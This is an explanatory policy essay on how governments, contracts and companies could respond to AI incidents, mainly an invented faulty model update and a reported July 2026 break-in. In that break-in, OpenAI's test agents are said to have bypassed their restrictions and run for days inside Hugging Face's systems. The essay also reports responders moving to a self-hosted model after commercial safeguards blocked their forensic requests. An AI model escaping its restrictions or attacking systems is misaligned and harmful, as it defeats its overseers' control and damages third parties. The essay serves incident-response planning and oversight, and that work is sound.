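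The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, including its source code. It can also ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act this is a request, but a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

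This power to withdraw a model would be awkward to use in a fast incident. Before asking for measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Lawyers could argue for weeks about whether a misplaced decimal point in one request out of 500 is a systemic risk. The Commission's request would also go to the developer, which has already restored the old model wherever it can, but B owns the servers that still have the new one.

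Under NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, large cloud providers must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and national authorities can give them binding instructions. These rules would suit an outage or a break-in much better than a model that copies figures badly. Other EU rules require deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, to stop using a system and tell the supplier and the authorities if they have reason to think it is dangerous. But EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay most of the high-risk rules until December 2027.

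The EU's formal rules also have a gap. Mehta points out that they mostly don't cover tools that developers build purely for internal use and never intend to sell. The July break-in involved an internal research model, so the strongest AI law in force might have barely applied to the most serious incident of the year until the model had entered someone else's computers.

### California and New York

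California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

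The Office of Emergency Services was one of the original FIRESCOPE partners, and few government bodies know more about ICS. But under SB 53, its job in an AI incident is to receive reports, including from the public, and from 2027 to publish an anonymised summary each year. It can't order a developer to withdraw a model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which can punish a company for hiding an incident but doesn't end the incident.

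The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

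The decimal-point fault fits none of these, even if one patient dies. The July break-in might fit the last. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions, and the test was meant to measure hacking, but a lawyer could dispute whether the agents deceived anyone and whether the catastrophic risk had grown.

Some of this may become clearer as California applies the law. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

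New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53 and uses the same revenue threshold for large developers, but it gives them 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

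New York would hear about a reportable incident within three days of its coming to light, and California within 15 days. New York's deadline is short enough to help with an incident that lasts for weeks. But New York's department, like California's emergency office, cannot order a model's withdrawal, so it could do little except ask questions and warn people.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI by having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. This helps explain why the laws contain so little about incident response. A published framework lets outsiders check what a company promised to do, and lawmakers could agree on this approach fairly easily because it leaves the company in charge.

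State and federal regulators have older powers over some deployers. The Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, although software that summarises patient notes may not count as one. A bank regulator can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. These officials could protect the people affected by one product, but none can tell provider B which version of a model to run for all 2,000 of its customers.

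### The federal government

The federal government relies mainly on companies' cooperation. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Its cybersecurity provisions aim to expand voluntary national security oversight of advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

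In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

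The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments don't cover what happens during an incident. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, though both sell other developers' models through their clouds. In the decimal-point example, a White House official could call the developer and cite its pledges, but the company with the faulty servers might never have made any.

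An official's phone call can still influence a company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one bill that would require approval before release as formalising what the administration already does in practice. A company that wants the government's goodwill may obey a request it could legally refuse. But this influence depends on who is in office and how much the company needs them, so a commander can't rely on it.

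Three larger bills on frontier AI are before Congress or in draft, along with a narrower one about shutting models down. None is law.

| Proposal | Who would check models | Power to block or halt |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models would need approval before release |
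| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary could block a release, and issue emergency orders to halt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers would have to keep a working means of shutdown | Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies |

Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July, without her former Republican partner. The original version, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), had sponsors from both parties and would have required audits, incident reports and risk assessments that varied with the size of the developer. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

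Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Licensing could stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, but it might delay the fix after a faulty model is released. If the law treated every update as a new release, customers might have to wait while the developer sought approval for the corrected version. Restoring the old, approved version should be simpler. Any licensing law would need a quick route for repairs.

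The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face an obvious way to seek compensation.

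Their main complaint is that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. Until then, the Secretary could order a model stopped but would have few of the inspectors and standards needed to decide when to do so.

The Kill Switch Act came out on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown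 in certain emergencies.

Throttling may be the most useful of those abilities, since a complete shutdown could itself hurt patients. If a developer can only switch everything off, the government cannot order anything milder.

As these accounts describe them, none of the four proposals would let an official direct a joint response by developers, cloud providers and deployers. The strongest would make the government better able to halt AI systems.

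Congress may also decide whether the states keep their own powers. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it took so much power from the states that it would do more harm than good as written. The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Developers understandably prefer receiving information from the government to receiving orders. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than FRONTIER and thought might make it harder to block a dangerous model.

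There is a decent argument that leaving out the power to direct is a mistake. On Tuesday evening, B loses money if it acts, and its customers' patients suffer if it doesn't. Governments exist to solve this kind of problem. An official who could order B to act by midnight, and decide later who pays, would prevent real harm.

But that official would have to know that B can restore the old model without breaking something else, and B's engineers are the people who know that. The federal coordinator in the Deepwater Horizon spill had clear legal authority and still depended on BP's expertise. A more sensible start would be a narrow power to set B a deadline for stopping the harm, with B choosing the method.

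### What contracts allow

For most incidents the fastest legal power is in a contract that nobody has read since signing it.

Amazon's standard cloud agreement, for example, lets the company suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to anyone else, could harm other customers' systems, or could expose Amazon to liability. Other cloud providers and AI developers have similar terms. If a deployer's agent started breaking into other companies' computers, the supplier could cut off the deployer in minutes, without asking a court or a regulator.

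These clauses mainly protect suppliers from badly behaved customers, but in the decimal-point example the customers have done nothing wrong. The developer might instead rely on its right to change or withdraw a version of its product, but that right covers only its own service. Its power over provider B depends on their private agreement, which may let the developer require B to install safety updates promptly or may only require B to make "reasonable efforts".

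Suppose the agreement lets the developer suspend B's licence to offer the model. B's 2,000 customers send about 8,300 requests an hour that involve copying figures from long documents, and the model gets about 17 of them wrong. Suspension would prevent those 17 errors, but it would also stop more than 8,000 correct answers and everything else the customers use the model for. The threat of suspension might prompt B to act, but carrying it out could easily hurt more patients than the fault does.

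A supplier can suspend its service, but it can't make the customer do anything else. A lender, for example, can lose access to the model and still refuse to reopen an application that it wrongly rejected. Besides the right to suspend, a useful contract would therefore include duties, such as answering the phone at night, restoring an earlier version within a set time, and passing notices on to resellers' customers.

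Contracts also bind only the parties that sign them. The developer can bind B, B can bind a software company that resells the model, and that company can bind the hospital, but the duty reaches the hospital only if each contract includes it. If each of the three contracts includes it 80 per cent of the time, the duty reaches the hospital in about half of cases (0.8^3 = 0.51).

### Why rivals keep quiet

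When nobody can give orders, the responders depend on what others choose to tell them. Companies have respectable reasons to say very little.

Competitors who talk to each other may be sued. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

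The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed to act together, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough by itself. Executives who express the same view in public haven't necessarily made such an agreement. But a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages, and even a weak case is expensive to defend, so a cautious lawyer will probably tell the engineers to stay off the call.

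Liability gives the lawyer another reason. Under the federal rules of evidence, a patient who sues generally can't use the developer's return to the old model as proof of negligence. That rule exists so that people aren't afraid to fix things. It gives much less protection to a message explaining the fault, such as an engineer telling three cloud providers, "We missed this in testing."

The reports often contain other people's confidential information too. The hospital's example of a wrong dose comes from a patient's notes, and the lender's example includes an applicant's income. Privacy law and customer contracts may stop the hospital or the lender from sending the original document to the developer, let alone to the developer's rivals. Privacy rules hindered even Anthropic's own engineers in 2025.

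When attackers could use a weakness, each additional organisation told about it is another possible source of a leak. If each one independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the method before the repair is ready, the chance of at least one leak is about 11 per cent with six organisations and about 45 per cent with 30. This is a good reason to tell the few organisations that can repair the models before the many that only use them, although the users might disagree.

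A developer can also gain by staying silent. Suppose six developers each discover one weakness a year that affects all of them. Reporting it loses the finder 2 units in embarrassment and staff time, and saves each of the other five 1 unit of harm. If everyone reports, each developer gains 5 units and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. If nobody reports, nobody gains anything. But a developer that stays silent while the others report gains the full 5. The group could stop sending warnings to a member that never contributes, but that would leave the member's users unprotected.

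### A fault's signature, and an agreement to hold back products

Antitrust law should hinder incident response less than the lawsuit suggests, because responders mostly need to share details that let another company recognise the same fault, such as a version number, the kind of document that triggers the error, or a stolen credential. Sharing these details is very different from agreeing with rivals to withhold products.

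In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. A society of professional engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to hold back their models because racing is dangerous would be making an uncomfortably similar argument, even if they were right about the danger.

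Telling a rival how to recognise a fault usually leaves the rival free to compete. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said jointly that sharing cybersecurity information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the sharing is properly designed. The information is typically technical, and companies share it to protect their systems.

| What one company might tell another | Do responders need it? | Antitrust risk |
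|---|---|---|
| The new version misplaces decimal points in tables that cross a page | Yes | Low |
| Here is a test document, with invented patients, that triggers the error | Yes | Low |
| Here are the hospitals that buy from us | Rarely, since each seller can send its own notice | High |
| Here are our prices and plans for the corrected version | No, apart from when it will be ready to install | High |
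| None of us should sell tools for long documents until spring | No | Very high |

Under this test, the developer and its cloud providers can restore the old model together without much difficulty. This is like a recall in which a manufacturer asks shops to stop selling a faulty kettle, and the shops can still compete with one another. The providers should still not share their prices or customer lists.

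Coordination needs more care when five rival developers have the same weakness. They can all receive the researcher's test requests, and each can then decide whether to suspend a feature, for its own reasons and with its own written record. If they agree that nobody will offer the feature until everyone is ready, they are no longer just sharing a signature but restricting what customers can buy. There may be a good safety case for a short joint suspension, but an engineer on call overnight shouldn't be the one to decide that it is legal.

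Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Their position seems sensible for incident response. A broad exemption could protect agreements that have little to do with safety, whereas guidance could include worked examples like those in the table. But guidance mainly describes what the agencies will do, and it wouldn't stop subscribers from suing.

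Companies can sometimes compare facts without revealing them. OpenAI and Hugging Face could each have put their suspicious credentials through a hash function, which turns text into a fixed string of characters that is hard to reverse. Matching strings would have shown that both companies had the same credential. This works for a long random password but badly for a list of hospitals, because anyone can hash the names of all the hospitals in the country and see which ones match.

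### Existing channels for sharing

The developers already have one channel for sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that all its member companies, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and worrying new capabilities.

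This agreement suits a weakness in five developers' models quite well, provided all five are members. It suits the other kinds of failure less well, because a misplaced decimal point isn't a security threat and the hospital, the lender and the shop don't belong to the forum. Hugging Face wasn't one of the six members that signed in 2025 either. The agreement lets companies pass on a warning, but it doesn't give anyone the power to make them send it or act on it.

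The main American legal protection for this kind of sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets private companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, with protection from liability and an exemption from antitrust law. Indicators include security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control. Companies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

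Stolen credentials and suspicious server names clearly qualify. A way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards probably does too, because it defeats a control, although Congress wrote the definition with ordinary computer systems in mind. An accidental error in copying figures almost certainly doesn't. The Act gives competitors no permission to exchange prices, customer lists or future competitive plans, so the four sellers couldn't rely on it to combine their customer lists.

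Companies also can't count on the Act being in force. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it in November, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. Anything companies share after that date will be protected only if Congress renews the Act again. A company lawyer who first has to check whether the Act is in force is unlikely to approve a message within the hour.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to what a joint response needs. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims for actions taken under those agreements. The attorney general must first find that the companies couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition. FEMA used this section during the Covid-19 pandemic to let makers and distributors of medical supplies plan together.

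An agreement for AI incidents would have to serve national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. That definition might cover a weakness that lets attackers use five developers' models against power companies, but it would be harder to apply to failures involving loan applications or kettles. The pandemic agreement took effect on 17 August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. A similar delay would be too long for provider B's customers, who need the old model back by midnight.

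## Deciding and rehearsing in advance

Five months is an extreme wait for permission to act, but a response run under ICS can have the same problem within hours. Faulty software can fail thousands of times while commanders write orders and pass them down.

### The pace of command and the pace of failure

Under ICS, responders plan their work in operational periods. The National Fire Plan's *Glossary of Terms* defines an operational period as the time scheduled for carrying out a given set of actions in the incident action plan, usually no more than 24 hours. Many responses use 12. In the oil company Shell's sample schedule for a 12-hour period, responders start carrying out a new plan about nine hours after the response begins. Until then, crews keep working under the orders they already have.

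Orders also take time to travel. Commanding all 10,000 deployers at a span of five would require six levels of supervisors. If each level needs 15 minutes to understand an order and pass it on, the order reaches the deployers after 90 minutes, and an answer takes another 90 minutes to come back. If each relay also has a 5 per cent chance of garbling the order, about a quarter of the deployers will get a garbled version. The more realistic response with 12 teams has two levels, so its orders arrive in half an hour.

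These delays are bad but tolerable for the misplaced decimal points. Once every platform has the update, the model produces about 83 wrong figures an hour, or about 125 in 90 minutes and 750 in nine hours.

The July break-in moved faster. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs 17,613 actions by OpenAI's agents, in about 6,280 clusters, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the number for each day. The link blogger skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the times of the first and last recovered actions as 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, which gives an average of about 163 actions an hour.

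| Day | Recovered actions | Average in 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 263 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 71 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 480 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 243 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 119 |

On the Saturday, the agents could have taken 480 actions while an order passed down six levels, and about 3,800 during a 12-hour operational period.

These numbers measure speed and give little information about harm. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed and "went nowhere". The agents also did not get into Hugging Face's own systems until after the first two days.

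A commander who can settle 12 requests an hour could never have answered 320 actions an hour one at a time, but nobody needed to, because the single decision to end the tests at OpenAI would have stopped the agents. People can therefore still command a response to very fast software, provided that they can decide to stop it without waiting for a meeting.

It also shouldn't have to wait until after a weekend. The busiest day of the break-in was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

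### Writing the decision down beforehand

The obvious remedy is to make some decisions before the incident. A pre-authorised action needs five parts:

- a named trigger
- a permitted action
- a person or system allowed to take it
- a time limit
- a review

An engineer must be able to check the trigger at three in the morning, so a count of errors works much better than "serious concern". The time limit prevents a precaution from becoming permanent just because everyone has forgotten it. Reviewers determine whether the action was right this time and whether the rule needs changing.

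OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule for its tests has most of these parts. Restarting is a separate decision, though, and OpenAI was still working out who could approve it when it published the plan. OpenAI is also building tools to halt all tests of a given kind across the company at once.

OpenAI's plans for training runs call for immediate containment of the worst behaviour and correction of less serious behaviour, either during the run or before the next one. Grading the response this way seems wise, because if a rule permits only a complete stop, tired people will look for reasons to think the trigger hasn't occurred.

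Brennen also lists whether to watch a fault or stop it among the topics that an AI incident policy should cover. Teams may disagree about this, because the diagnosis team learns more while errors keep arriving and the harm team wants no more of them. With the misplaced decimal points, the rule should be to stop, because the developer can keep a copy of the new model for study and restore the old one for customers. The choice is harder with an agent that has broken into several companies. Watching it for ten minutes might reveal another victim, but it also gives the agent ten more minutes in the companies' systems.

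Deployers can write rules too, and theirs may be the simplest. The online shop could hold any refund larger than the price of the item until an employee reviews it. That rule would have caught the kettle refund, and nobody would have needed to know about decimal points, updates or the other 9,999 deployers.

### A rule for the faulty update

The developer needs a trigger that will work for errors it hasn't thought of. It could take 2,000 requests an hour from customers who have agreed to this, run each through both the old and new versions, and count how often the two copy out different figures.

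Suppose that a sound update produces a harmless difference in one request in 10,000, an average of 0.2 per hourly sample, and that the faulty update produces one in 500, an average of four. These rates are invented, like the rest of the example. The developer could then adopt this rule:

| Part | Rule for a new version |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Four or more differences in one hourly sample |
| Permitted action | Return direct customers to the old version and ask the cloud providers to stop installing the new one |
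| Who may take it | The on-call engineer, or the monitoring software if the engineer doesn't answer within ten minutes |
| Time limit | Four hours, after which the incident commander must renew or cancel the action |
| Review | An engineer who didn't work on the update checks the differences by hand within an hour |

The choice of four comes from the cost of false alarms. If the differences arise independently, the chance of exactly *k* of them in a sample that averages λ is

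e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

which is the Poisson distribution. Suppose the comparison runs for three days after each update, and that five updates in every 100 are faulty.

| Differences needed | Sound updates withdrawn by mistake, out of 95 | Average number of hourly samples needed to catch a faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Raising the trigger from two to four delays the response to a faulty update by about 40 minutes, and the developer's direct customers get about 22 more wrong figures in that time. That adds up to about 110 more wrong figures over the five faulty updates, but the higher trigger also avoids 68 needless withdrawals.

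Those withdrawals would hurt deployers. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 direct customers have built something that works only with the new version, and each loses $100 an hour without it. A four-hour false alarm would cost them $80,000 in total. Over 100 updates, false alarms would cost them about $5.5 million with a trigger of two and about $31,000 with a trigger of four.

Some of the harm won't be financial. A hospital that has carefully tested its software with the new version might be less safe if the old one came back without warning mid-shift. Each deployer should therefore be able to choose beforehand between an automatic switch and an urgent phone call. Another reason to ask first is that false alarms mostly harm different people from those whom real alarms protect.

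The table understates false alarms because real differences cluster. One customer might send the same confusing invoice 50 times in an hour. Counting each customer only once would help, and the developer could adjust the trigger after watching a few good updates.

In the example, the update went live on the developer's own service at midday on Monday. Under this rule, direct customers would probably have been back on the old version by about 3 p.m., 26 hours earlier than they were. That would have spared them about 870 wrong figures. The cloud providers weren't due to start installing the update until Monday evening, so if they had agreed to wait, the hospital and the lender would never have received it.

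The time limit needs a default in case the commander doesn't answer. If the developer has restored the old version, it should stay, since customers were using it without trouble last week. But a complete pause leaves deployers with nothing for every extra hour it lasts, so when it reaches its limit, the monitoring software should page the next person with authority over the pause.

All of this would bind provider B only if B had agreed to it. The supply contract could require B to stop installing a version as soon as the developer asks, and to keep the old version ready for three days after each update. B would have to keep some servers in reserve, which costs money, but the companies could negotiate who pays for them before an incident rather than during one.

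### When the responders are AI agents

Hugging Face used AI agents to work out what OpenAI's agents had done. Its agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the order of the attack and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried leading models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked its requests because evidence of an attack looks very much like an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model checked and ready before an incident. Most companies could do this fairly cheaply, though a model large enough to be useful may need expensive hardware.

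Agents make the span-of-control rule harder to apply. One supervisor can start 50 of them in a minute, and they can run continuously without shift changes. But somebody still has to read what they produce, answer their questions and notice when they go wrong.

Research on supervising robots offers a way to count them. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, described "fan-out", the number of robots that one person can run at once. If *N* is how long an agent can safely be left alone and *I* is how long the supervisor must then spend on it, fan-out is roughly

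*N* / *I*.

A fuller version adds one, for the agent that the supervisor is dealing with while the others work. Here are some invented numbers for the decimal-point response:

| Agent's task | Time left alone | Attention needed | Rough fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for an unknown cause | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 |
| Drafting answers to deployers | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 5 |
| Switching customers back one at a time | 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 |

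The ICS guideline of five happens to suit the second task, but five agents would be too many for the first and needlessly few for the third.

Fan-out gives a high estimate because it assumes that agents need help one at a time, in turn. If each needs five minutes of attention about every 37 minutes, the formula allows seven agents. The earlier queueing model allowed only five, to keep the average wait to ten minutes. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied the control of several drones at once, found that including such waits cut the predicted number by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. A 67 per cent cut would reduce the 30 agents in the last row to ten.

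The time an agent can safely be left alone is also hard to measure, and it's easy to confuse with the time before the agent asks for help. OpenAI's agents worked for days without asking for help, which would give them a very high fan-out by the second measure but doesn't show that they could safely be left alone for that long.

A developer should therefore start with a small number of agents for each supervisor and increase it after checking their work. Unity of command still makes sense, so every agent should have one named person who gives it instructions and can stop it. Otherwise, two supervisors might each assume the other is watching.

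*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent respond to its own mistakes. A developer writes rules in nearly ordinary English. Each rule names a tool whose use triggers a check, describes what counts as an incident and explains how to repair it. In one example, the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, so it deletes the copy and then looks for other exposed files.

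The agent checks the relevant rules after each step. If it finds an incident, it makes the repair, abandons its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. The tests covered agents that write code, agents that operate a computer and "embodied" agents, which act in physical or simulated surroundings. The system detected more than 90 per cent of incidents, and its repairs and new rules each succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

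That performance is useful, but the system still needs supervision. Suppose it detects exactly 90 per cent of incidents and repairs 95 per cent of those it detects. It would then resolve 855 of every 1,000 incidents and leave 145 for someone else to handle. Human responders miss things too, and the study's agents act far sooner than a person could.

AIR's rules resemble pre-authorised actions in having a trigger, a condition and a permitted repair, but the agent adds them without asking a person to approve them, and they have no expiry date. If the agent has misunderstood what went wrong, a rule may keep blocking harmless work until someone investigates. A developer using such a system should probably let new rules last for a day and have an engineer read them before they become permanent.

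An AI system is safer advising people than acting alone, but advising brings its own errors. The assistant that Microsoft researchers tested on eight outages omitted almost half of the actions it should have suggested. An engineer who treats its list as complete could easily miss the rest.

In AIR, the agent that made a mistake also has to judge whether it was a mistake. This is risky in any incident, but especially in a shared-cause failure, because the developer may be responding with help from the same model that is failing at 10,000 deployers.

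Suppose the developer's staff give the error log to an agent running on the new version. The log is long and full of figures, the kind of document the new version gets wrong. The agent could report 3.3 errors an hour instead of 33, and the commander might reasonably decide that B can wait until morning.

Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than it appears to. If each accepts one bad repair in 20, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in 400. If they run on the same model and share the same blind spot, both could accept the same one in 20, and the second agent would then make people more confident without catching any more bad repairs.

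The responding agents should run on a different model, ideally from another developer, although competing models can share weaknesses. For jobs like counting errors, a short ordinary program is better still. It can have bugs of its own, but it won't have the one the update introduced.

### What existing exercises rehearse

Rules like these are guesses until people have tried them. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held its first exercise for AI security incidents on 13 June 2024. MeriTalk reported that more than 50 experts from government and technology companies took part in the four-hour session. It was a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented incident without touching real systems.

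CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise that tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The exercise aimed to find opportunities for sharing information, examine how companies respond to a multi-stage incident, and improve their plans and the government's. CISA released the finished playbook in January 2025. It guides voluntary cooperation between companies and the government, and doesn't put anyone in command.

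The playbook also wouldn't apply to the misplaced decimal points. Its definition of an incident, quoted by Raunak and Cihon, requires something to endanger an AI system or its information "without lawful authority", and the developer had the authority to release its own bad update. In May 2026, NIST was still planning its guidance on malfunctions, although the government's AI Action Plan had already called for AI to be included in existing incident response doctrine.

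In-Q-Tel's exercises come closer to this kind of failure. Participants spend 60 minutes role-playing a fictional, high-stakes incident. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes while officials are relying on it to decide whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is real. Nobody has attacked the tool. The participants have to decide what to do with a system they need but can no longer trust, and the hospital faces the same decision on Tuesday. An hour is short enough for a company to repeat the exercise several times a year with different people.

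*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from October, describes exercises with another purpose, in which senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies privately worked through how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

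This planning mainly concerned how to educate members of Congress and shape the laws that would follow. Companies and everyone else affected by those laws have good reasons to prepare for that, but such planning can't restore the old model on provider B's servers. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't regard them as inevitable, so it may also rehearse technical responses. Anthropic declined to comment.

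### How to measure readiness

CISA's stated aims don't include any times to beat. A developer that wants to know whether it is improving could record four things in each exercise:

| Measure | How to record it | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to declare | From the first complaint to a provisional declaration | Three teams are still investigating separately after two hours |
| Reports per supervisor | Everyone who brings the supervisor decisions, including agents and outside companies, and how long they wait | The commander has five direct reports on the chart and 11 callers |
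| Handover errors | The new commander answers ten questions about the briefing from memory | The new commander thinks provider C has the faulty version |
| Time until the last provider acts | From the first request until every platform is safe | Two platforms are safe by nine o'clock and the third is still waiting at breakfast |

The last measure is the easiest to obscure with an average. Suppose the old model is running again after one hour on the developer's own service, three hours at provider A and 14 hours at provider B. The average is six hours, but B's customers would receive about 233 of the 317 wrong figures given out after the request, or nearly three-quarters.

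The organisers should test handovers by asking the new commander for facts that matter, such as which provider hasn't replied and what the commander may do without permission. They should also decide in advance what counts as a wrong answer. Wrongly believing that B has already restored the old model is more serious than forgetting a press officer's name, because the commander can look up the name but won't think to ring B.

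A tabletop exercise will make some of these times look far too short, because participants only have to say that they would restore the old version. To find out how long it takes, each cloud provider would have to restore an old version for a few test accounts that no customer uses. B would then discover, before anybody's medical notes depended on the servers, that it had given them away. The companies could hold this drill twice a year, and at least one of the drills should start on a Saturday with little warning.

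Teams running these exercises will have few results to compare. If the time to declare an incident falls from 90 minutes to 60 between two exercises, the team may have improved, or the second fault may have been easier to spot. Repeating the same incident makes the times comparable but lets people memorise the answer. A sensible compromise is to keep the number of complaints and providers the same and change the fault, for example from misplaced decimal points to missing pages.

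Some exercises should have no common fault. The organisers would send in a dozen unrelated complaints about different products, several of them alarming, and count how many customers lose access to a working model before the team realises that the complaints share no fault.
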